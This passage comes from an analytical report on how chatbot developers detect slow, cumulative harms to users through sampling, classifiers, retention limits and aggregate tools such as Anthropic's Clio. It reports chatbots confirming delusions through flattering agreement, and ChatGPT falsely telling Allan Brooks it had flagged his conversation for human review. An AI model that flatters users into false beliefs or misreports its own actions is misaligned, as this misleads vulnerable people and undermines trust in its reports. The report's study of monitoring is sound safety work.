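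To keep a running total, the developer needs to store only one number per account and could delete the text as soon as the classifier had scored it. The number has to stay attached to the account, so this method can work even if text is kept only briefly, but it fails if the developer forbids linking conversations.

### Random samples break up the sequence

A developer that can't examine everything may take a random sample. Suppose it draws one conversation in 1,000, and a user has 50 conversations.

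- The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 95.12%.
- The chance that it includes exactly one is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999 to the power of 49, or 4.76%.
- That leaves 0.12% for two or more.

With a million such users, the sample would contain 50,000 conversations from about 48,800 people. Only about 1,200 people would appear more than once, usually in two conversations that might be months apart. Even if the developer drew ten times as many conversations, or one in 100, only 9% of users would appear twice or more and about 1% three times or more.

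The developer could instead sample one user in 1,000 and include all of that user's conversations. The sample would still contain 50,000 conversations, so reading it would take just as long. It would cover 1,000 people, with each person's conversations complete and in order.

Sampling users' full histories covers far fewer people than sampling single conversations. If one user in 10,000 is harmed, 100 of the million users are harmed, and a sample of 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The sample of single conversations would include about five, but it would show only one conversation from each, which would probably look as harmless as Owen's. To find a rare slow harm, a developer has to sample full histories and choose more of them from groups where it expects the harm.

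In late 2024, Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking aloud with ChatGPT. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined the study group and stayed in it. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Automated classifiers labelled the conversations, and the researchers linked the labels to internal user identifiers. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers stored only the labels.

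Most users in the study wrote in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The researchers concluded that it is important to study specific groups of users as well as platform-wide averages. A random sample of conversations would also have contained those cues, but it couldn't have shown how few people produced them.

The study shows that, before the reports of 2025, OpenAI could already follow users over time without human review. But it would probably have missed Owen, because he types rather than speaks and six conversations a week would not make him one of the heaviest users. The classifiers' five broad themes were loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, with no theme for delusion. Such a study also depends on guessing correctly who is at risk, and Phang and colleagues say they assumed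 a strong link between heavy use and emotional use.

### What a 30-day window can hold

A short retention period removes part of the sequence even when the developer links everything that remains. A 30-day window can hold all of a crisis that develops over three weeks, plus nine days from before it began, when the user was still well, but it never holds more than a sixth of a drift that takes six months.

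Suppose a user's average score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 26 weeks. The user has six conversations a week, and their scores are independent. To check whether the user is changing, the developer compares the mean score in the second half of the record with the mean in the first half. Again it sets its limit so that it wrongly flags 4% of users who aren't changing.

With the full record, each half contains 78 conversations. The expected difference between the halves is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the developer detects 91% of such users. With only 30 days of records, each half contains about 13 conversations. The expected difference falls to 0.08 and the standard deviation rises to 0.39, so the developer detects 6% of these users, hardly more than its false alarm rate.

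The developer might still notice the user in the sixth month, when their scores average about 0.9 and would probably stand out from other users' scores. But by then the drift has gone on for five months, and without older records the developer can't tell whether this user has changed or has always written this way, as the novelist has. A short window therefore makes detection later and less certain.

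How much this matters depends on how long real cases last. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides by users who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for several weeks or months beforehand. The reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. A 30-day window might cover all of a case that lasted several weeks, but not one that lasted months.

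### Counting conversations and counting people

Suppose a developer's classifiers flag 1,000 conversations in a month. These could come from 1,000 people with one flagged conversation each, or from 20 people with 50 each. Without account identifiers, the developer can't tell which.

A thousand people who each have one such conversation might need a better reply from the chatbot and a helpline number. Twenty people who return almost twice a day are much closer to the pattern that families and clinicians described in 2025, and a helpline number they have already seen 49 times is unlikely to change much.

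A rise in the count is just as ambiguous, and 20 people whose condition is rapidly worsening would barely change it among hundreds of millions of users. Without identifiers, the logs of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants could look like chats from thousands of people.

Counting users instead of conversations solves the problem only within the period of the count. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If these are the same people every week, 0.07% of users are affected over a year, and their trouble is serious and lasting. If they are different people each week, the yearly figure is about 3.6%, and most of them show signs only briefly. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the weekly figure alone. To assess a cumulative harm, a developer would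 need to know how many of the users counted this week were also counted last week.

### The same distress, together or dispersed

The difficulty in all these calculations is that the developer doesn't see the whole sequence. Peart and colleagues tested part of a separate question, which is whether an automated system would recognise gradual distress if it could see the whole sequence.

Researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at low, medium or high severity. Every scenario used the same 21 everyday messages, such as a request for help replying to a friend, and added five signs of distress that the user mentions in passing. In the depression scenarios, the user was withdrawing from people, struggling to concentrate, eating badly, lacking motivation and sleeping poorly. The signs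 were intended to cause concern together without any one of them amounting to a crisis.

In one version of each scenario, all five signs appeared together in message 21. In another, they appeared one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version had no signs. The researchers tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations and graded each model's reply to message 21 on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had separately decided what reply they would expect in each case. Where they differed, the researchers used the weaker of the two expected replies.

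| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs dispersed | At least suggested support, signs dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

All six models responded more weakly when the signs of distress were dispersed. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress in 1% of conversations when the signs came together and in 57% when they were dispersed. The support workers expected nearly the same reply to both versions. Only one expected a weaker reply to dispersed signs, and only in one scenario.

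The 3% and 6% make the result look starker than it is. As the last column shows, five of the six models at least suggested in most dispersed conversations that the user might want support. The researchers also graded only the reply to message 21. A model that had recommended a doctor at message 11 and did not repeat the advice would have received no credit for it, which may exaggerate the effect of dispersing the signs.

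The grading may be biased toward Anthropic's models, which scored best, because the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also an Anthropic model. However, the first author regraded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and the two sets of grades agreed closely. The large gap between developers' models suggests that language models don't have to respond weakly to dispersed signs.

Peart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues that presented messages about suicide risk to assistants in three ways. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received the messages separately, in 50% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and in 87.5% when a single prompt combined them. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, so that instruction may explain some of the improvement. If so, that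 is encouraging for monitoring, because developers can give their monitoring software the same instruction.

The chatbot's behaviour can also change during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that concerning behaviour by chatbots increased as simulated conversations went on. It rose earlier and more steeply when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to have their experiences glorified. Checking only the first few replies would therefore understate the risk.

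Peart and colleagues tested how models respond within a single conversation, not how well monitoring works across conversations. Their models had every earlier message and were helping with an everyday task, whereas monitoring software would only look for signs of harm. The conversations were also scripted, so when a model asked how the user was, the user never answered. The researchers used the models through an API, with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. Consumer chatbots have other safeguards, including OpenAI's safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts into later conversations.

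Even so, the results suggest that linking Owen's sixty conversations would not be enough. The system reading them would also have to connect a missed football match in week four with a question about sleep in week five and a cancelled lunch in week six. Peart and colleagues point out that making a system more sensitive to such remarks may also lead it to raise concerns about a user who merely mentions one late night.

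## Automated classifiers that choose what people review

To balance false alarms against missed cases, developers use classifier scores to choose which conversations to examine more closely, and most of the others go unread.

### From a category to a flag

Triage begins with a written definition of what to look for. OpenAI's definitions, which it calls taxonomies, describe sensitive conversations and how the chatbot should reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas: psychosis and mania, including milder signs such as an isolated delusion; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, where a user grows attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions.

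People or models then label examples, and even experts disagree about the labels. Clinicians who judged for OpenAI whether replies in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They judged only the chatbot's text, not the user's state of mind.

The developer can train a small model on labelled examples. It can also write instructions for a large language model, as Phang and colleagues did in their study of ChatGPT users. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a plain question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. They gave the model the message with some of the preceding conversation, and it answered yes, no or unsure.

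Five of the classifiers were broad and the other 20 were narrow. A narrow one ran only if a related broad one, such as the one for loneliness or dependence, had detected its theme. Since most conversations have little emotional content, this saved a lot of computing and let the researchers run about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. But if a broad classifier missed a sign of loneliness, vulnerability or another broad theme, the system could record "no" for the related narrow classifiers without running them. The broad classifiers would probably have found nothing in Owen's cheerful questions about tide tables, so the narrow ones would not have run.

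Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT, and expect the classifiers to mislabel some individual conversations. The classifiers are accurate enough for comparing groups of users, but they are a weak basis for choosing whose conversations a human reviewer should read.

If the classifier produces a score, the developer also has to choose the threshold above which it flags a conversation. Lowering the threshold improves recall, the share of real cases that the classifier catches, but usually reduces precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. In August 2025, it reported that it had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier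 had underestimated how serious the content was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

### Where a flagged conversation goes

A flag can change which model answers the user, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or only add to a count. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones, which gives the user a more careful reply without involving an employee.

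OpenAI reserved human review mainly for threats to other people. According to its August 2025 post, when it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police because, it said, ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private. The chatbot was supposed to direct those users to a crisis line instead. OpenAI's later alerts for parents were a partial exception.

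OpenAI's reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police is strong, because an officer at the door can make a suicidal crisis worse, and users who feared such a visit might stop confiding. But it doesn't settle whether the company's own reviewers should read these conversations. They could study a sample to learn how the trouble developed, without telling anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

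In October 2025, OpenAI published the counts from its three areas as shares of weekly users and of messages. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, the figure used to calculate the last column.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
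| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Of the two suicide figures, the share of users includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. It also noted that one person may appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The company called the figures initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that later ones might not be comparable, which would make slow harm hard to track. If OpenAI reported 0.10% a year later, outsiders could not tell whether more users were in trouble or the classifier had improved.

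Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and for not committing to regular updates. It also asked why OpenAI had chosen these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. This is a sensible way to rank emergencies, but it gives low priority to a belief that hardens over ten weeks.

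The estimates also appeared in a post whose main claim was that ChatGPT now fell short of the desired behaviour 65–80% less often. Raicu reports that Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, had already warned that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. But an estimate of half a million people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania is unflattering, and outsiders had no comparable figure of their own.

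### The base-rate problem

To see why rare conditions are so hard to detect, suppose a developer runs a classifier on 800 million weekly users, 0.07% of whom are affected. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% (both rates are invented).

- There are 560,000 affected users. The classifier flags 448,000 of them and misses 112,000.
- The other 799.4 million users are not affected. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 8 million.
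- It therefore flags about 8.4 million people, of whom 448,000 are real cases, so its precision is 5.3%.

The classifier wrongly flags nearly 18 people for each real case, even though it flags only 1% of unaffected users. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged person, the developer would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers.

If sensitivity stayed at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.056%, or about one in 1,800 unaffected users, for half of the flagged users to be real cases. A stricter threshold might lower the rate that far, but it would also miss more real cases.

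Developers can instead pass the flagged conversations to a slower, better model. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and discards 95% of the false ones. That leaves about 403,000 real cases and 400,000 false ones, so precision rises to 50% and the number of reviewers needed falls to about 3,300. The two stages together catch 72% of affected users. This works only if the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and both might well wrongly flag a novelist's scenes about secret discoveries.

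The precision a classifier needs depends on what happens after it flags a conversation. Eighteen false flags for each real case may be tolerable if a flag only moves the user to a more careful model, since the worst result is a slightly stiff answer about a novel. That error rate is harder to accept when flags lead to human review, because a stranger then reads the private conversations of 18 people who were never in danger. A developer can reasonably set a loose threshold for changing the reply and a much stricter one for human review, so that reviewers never see most of the flagged conversations.

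False positives distort counts too. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates. If 0.07% were the raw share of users flagged by a classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 0.05% false-positive rate, the true share would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 people instead of 560,000. A developer can correct for these errors once it has measured how often they occur.

### Labelling the chatbot's replies instead

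Akpinar and colleagues propose counting risk factors in the chatbot's replies. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a labeller can recognise in a single reply.

Four of these concern how the chatbot presents itself: claiming to have consciousness, a human life history, a physical body or emotions. The others concern its relationship with the user: appealing to its own needs to keep the user talking, presenting itself as a substitute for people, promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence, and helping the user violate someone else's privacy. The definitions exclude behaviour that only resembles these. A chatbot may summarise a debate about machine consciousness, as long as it doesn't claim to be conscious.

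Real examples with suitable labels are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. For each behaviour, software produced 700 single prompts and 300 scenarios of up to six turns, designed to make a chatbot misbehave. For most behaviours, the researchers gave these to three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another model, usually GPT-5.4, then judged each reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority answer became the label. This produced 47,062 replies and 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

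The best detector works in two stages. Software first turns a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model for each behaviour uses them to estimate the probability that the reply shows that behaviour. The researchers set the threshold low enough for this stage to catch at least 90% of real cases in the tuning data. Only replies above the threshold go to a large language model, and the detector flags a reply only if the language model also finds the behaviour.

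| Detector | Precision | Recall | Calls to the language model saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Language model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Both in sequence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

The sequence is more precise than the language model alone because each stage can filter out the other's false positives, and its recall is only slightly lower. All the detectors did worst on claims to have emotions. The researchers deliberately included many positive cases in the test data used to measure precision. Such replies are rarer in ordinary traffic, so the base-rate problem would lower precision there.

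The method does cost less when the behaviours are rare. The researchers also tried it on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models. Checking every reply for eight behaviours would mean asking the language model about 80,500 questions. The first stage cut that by 97.1%, to roughly 2,300. A developer could therefore afford to screen every reply its chatbot gives, which would be infeasible with human readers and expensive with a large model alone.

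The results were different for DelusionEval, a set of conversations from the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. The two-stage detector flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 replies. Flags clustered within single replies as well as between neighbouring ones. When a reply contained one behaviour, such as a claim to be conscious, others were between 3.6 and 15.3 times as likely as usual to appear in it. A developer could use these clusters to distinguish a stray sentence from a chatbot that has settled into a role.

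But Akpinar and colleagues did not run the detectors on the linked histories of a live product's users, so they don't know how flags build up across conversations over several months. They also don't know which patterns of flags come before harm. They say future work should, above all, compare the chatbot's behaviour over time with independent assessments of how users fared. They advise against using the flags to judge individual users.

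The list also has no entry for praising a weak hypothesis. The nearest entry applies only if the chatbot promises to agree regardless of evidence, whereas Owen's chatbot just called his question a good one and helped with his letters. It could encourage him for ten weeks without being flagged.

### Allan Brooks and Adam Raine

Adler tested classifiers that do measure this sort of encouragement. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced through ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on it. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent about 300 hours on the supposed discovery and believed in it for around three weeks.

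With Brooks's permission, Adler analyzed the transcript using classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published as part of its research with MIT. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools could have seen the signs.

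The test is good evidence that software could recognise what ChatGPT was doing to Brooks without anyone reading the conversation, but weaker evidence that triage would have selected him for review. That depends on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations, and Phang and colleagues found that some of their classifiers flagged far more often than others. If ChatGPT also agreed unwaveringly with half of the people who asked it to check an email, a high score would not have distinguished Brooks from them. But OpenAI might have learned something more useful from the scores, that the model flattered many of its users.

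Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety work. Whether software could raise flags is a separate question from why flags led to so little action in 2025.

When Brooks began to see that the mathematics was worthless, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself, and it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. It had not, because ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained this ability. A user who knew less than Adler might reasonably stop looking for help because they expected a reviewer to step in.

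The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, involves far more explicit messages. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that the company's moderation system scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, they say, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. They allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

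These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in its reply to the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The scores show what OpenAI's systems detected only if they were produced at the time. If someone calculated them later with the same classifier, they show only what the systems could have detected.

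If the counts are right, the way a developer adds up its flags greatly affects what it notices. A threshold of 90% would have reduced 377 flags to 23, while a weekly count for the account would have shown a steep rise. But the Raines also allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so flags and use rose by roughly similar factors. A developer that tracked the share of his messages that were flagged might have seen almost no change. Phang and colleagues used such shares in their user statistics, which makes sense for comparing heavy and light users but could hide a crisis in someone who is writing more and more.

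The complaint also gives an example of a classifier working without context. On the day he died, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the photograph 0% for self-harm, although months of earlier messages had made its meaning plain.

### What the classifiers leave out

Software can judge a message in the context of earlier ones. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Rath, Armstrong and Gorman had Claude Opus 4.1 review the whole conversation so far after each turn and judge whether it had become parasocial, meaning that the user was forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. This was a small feasibility study that dealt only with context inside one conversation. Owen starts a new conversation almost every day, and such a checker would have no context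 from his earlier ones.

Context doesn't help if the developer hasn't defined the harm. OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models in this area covered suicide and self-harm until October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. A classifier finds more cases of a harm that someone has already described, so it can shorten the detection lag only after a person has noticed the first few cases.

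Developers might look for new categories in public records of AI incidents, but these lean towards sudden and dramatic events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that databases built from news reports tend to under-represent chronic, diffuse harms. They also tried to count conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Using one database, they arrived at two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 concerned individual people, and one of the others was a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Outsiders who use such a database to check a developer's numbers may therefore be counting those same numbers again.

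Language also changes in ways that a classifier's training data does not cover. Akpinar and colleagues excluded role-play from their training data. When they tried the detectors on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, a convention familiar to users of companion chatbots. The simple statistical model flagged far fewer. It isn't clear which model was right, because a lonely user may or may not take a described hug as fiction. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, so their figures do not cover users who confide in other languages.

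A developer can find such errors only by checking the classifier's answers, usually by having people read a sample of the conversations it has flagged. Akpinar and colleagues point out that this exposes users' conversations to reviewers, and recommend testing on synthetic and research data instead. They acknowledge that a classifier's calibration, which is how well its scores match real probabilities, may not carry over to live traffic.

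Reading flagged conversations would also measure only precision. To measure recall, people have to read conversations the classifier didn't flag and look for missed cases. In the example of 800 million users, the classifier misses 112,000 affected people among the nearly 792 million it doesn't flag, or about one in 7,000. To find ten of them, reviewers would have to read the conversations of roughly 70,000 people, nearly all of them unaffected. A limit on human review hinders the developer most here, because no classifier has flagged the cases reviewers need to find.

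Transcripts donated by harmed users, like Brooks's, partly get round this problem. A developer can run its classifiers on them and see how many known cases they would have caught, without opening anyone else's conversations. But people can donate only after they, or someone close to them, have recognised the harm, and Owen still thinks he has made a discovery.

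## Summarising millions of conversations without reading them

Classifiers count only harms that somebody has already defined, and the people who might notice a new harm rarely read ordinary conversations. Aggregate analysis, which shows staff only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, partly solves both problems. Anthropic does this with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

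### How Clio works

Anthropic published the method in 2024. Language models carry out most of the steps.

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow it by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns an election.
2. Clio extracts facets from each conversation, which are the attributes that analysts want to compare. It calculates some directly, such as the number of turns. For others a model answers a question, such as what the user is asking for overall, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
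3. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Similar answers get similar numbers.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
5. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
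6. A more capable model names and describes each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details. It sees 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that it can work out what sets the cluster apart.
7. A model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
8. A model groups the clusters into broader ones, and those into broader ones still, so that analysts can start with a few dozen themes and work down to thousands.

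In the last step, the number of clusters shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. With L levels, that factor is the number of top clusters divided by the number of bottom clusters, raised to the power 1/(L − 1). To get from 1,000 clusters to 10 in three levels, the factor is the square root of 0.01, which is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

The second step might reduce Owen's week-eight letter to "draft a letter to a government scientist about a research result". The letter would join a cluster of similar requests, and an analyst would see the cluster's name, its size and perhaps how fast it was growing.

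Anthropic estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours. The company does not publish its values of k, because spammers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Anthropic first tested whether Clio could recover known topics. Its researchers had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

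Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations covering 18 harmful or unethical topics. Anthropic thinks the models were evasive about such material when writing and summarising the conversations. Some of the topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

In both tests the researchers gave Clio the list of broad topics, so the scores measure how well it sorts conversations into predefined categories, which is easier than discovering new ones. The researchers also had Clio generate its own top-level categories and compared them with the originals. Most were sensible, but a good share of the questions about geopolitics ended up in a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

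Reviewers then read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and compared them with Clio's summaries. The summaries were accurate in 96% of cases. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

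A tool designed to avoid human review still needs a small amount of it, because nobody can check a summary without reading the original.

### Finding a pattern nobody has named

A self-harm classifier scores each conversation only for self-harm, so its scores don't show what else the conversations have in common. Clustering groups conversations by similarity. If many people begin to ask for the same unusual thing, the summaries of their conversations have similar embeddings and form a cluster, which a model names even if no employee had thought to look for it. An analyst still has to notice the cluster and decide whether it matters.

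Anthropic found a spam network this way. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and none of the conversations broke a rule on its own. Staff noticed the large cluster, investigated the accounts and banned them. In safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit.

Clio can also reveal errors in safety classifiers. A model rated each conversation in a sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed. Researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the cluster names suggested why. The classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

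A person looking for cases the classifier missed may have to read thousands of harmless conversations. Comparing clusters avoids most of that work, provided there are enough missed cases to form a cluster and the second model detects them.

However, Clio groups conversations only according to the questions that analysts choose. If they ask what users want, Clio groups Owen's letter with other letters and his question about sleep with other health questions. Asking how users regard their own ideas might group him with other people who believe they have made a great discovery, but an analyst would have to think of that question. The analyst would need only a rough idea of where to look, not the definition of the harm that a classifier requires.

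In October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations. One of the thousands of resulting clusters was titled "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". Its conversations ranged from dream symbolism to philosophical ideas about consciousness, and Anthropic presented it as one of three particularly interesting uses. A reader can't tell from the title whether the users were all curious people and philosophy students or whether some were losing touch with reality.

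### The disempowerment study

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger search for harms like Owen's. They used Clio to look for conversations on Claude's consumer service that might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic.

The researchers define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mainly rated a conversation's potential to have these effects. They call the potential to make beliefs inaccurate "reality distortion potential". It is severe when the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, and the user hardly ever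 questions it.

To arrive at these categories, they had a model summarise what a set of conversations revealed about users' power and independence, clustered the summaries, and combined the results with their own reasoning. This is good evidence that aggregate analysis can help define a harm, although in this case somebody had already chosen the general subject.

The main analysis covered 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

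Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion. It used the same scale for four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, or been "actualised", as the researchers call it. For example, a user might have told Claude "you've opened my eyes", or have ended a relationship because of a false belief.

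| Finding | Share of all conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

Sharma and colleagues point out that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

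In one cluster of conversations, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were the targets of organised surveillance, and in another it agreed that they were prophets or divine beings. Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, and outright invention was rare. In most clusters the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end, so a developer that relied on their complaints would have been slow to discover the problem.

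The figures are less precise than they look. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 chose the same label 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% figure is lenient because, on a four-step scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one step only when the right answer was "severe".

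Fifty conversations are also too few to measure a rare error. If the model had wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as severe for reality distortion, that would account for about 550 of the 1,140 severe ratings. The count could also be too low, because the first screening step removed about 12% of relevant conversations in a test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates, and the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

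### What a single transcript cannot show

Sharma and colleagues state that privacy restrictions limited them to analysing single transcripts. They therefore concentrated on disempowerment within one situation, and chose the four aggravating conditions partly because a single transcript can reveal them.

The privacy limits also restricted what the researchers could infer about users. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it may never return to that conversation to say so. If they complain in a new conversation, the researchers can't connect the two. The researchers found no cases in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they caution that this is not evidence that no such cases exist, because people may take years to realise it has happened to them.

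The researchers therefore consider their rates of actualised harm a likely lower bound. This is plausible, since the method must have missed many cases. But they had only a handful of real examples to check the actualised-harm classifiers against, so false positives may have offset some of the misses.

The model's instructions for rating reality distortion are to consider the cumulative effect of the whole conversation, including increasingly confident claims that the user gradually accepts. Owen gradually accepted such claims too, but over sixty conversations, and the model would probably rate each one as none or mild. The researchers also could not tell whether the 720 conversations with actualised reality distortion came from 720 people or far fewer.

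This is unusually direct evidence that privacy rules kept a developer's researchers from studying cumulative harm. The researchers needed to link data from the same user, which doesn't require anyone to read the text. Anthropic could presumably have linked its ratings this way, as Phang and colleagues had done with their labels at OpenAI, if it had been willing to change its rules. Sharma and colleagues recommend that later studies interview users and analyse several conversations together to capture compounding effects.

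### A year of rated conversations

One week of data can't show whether a harm is becoming more common. Ordinary Claude data was available for research only for a limited time, even if the conversations remained in users' accounts. Sharma and colleagues therefore used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and applied the same ratings as they had to the one-week data.

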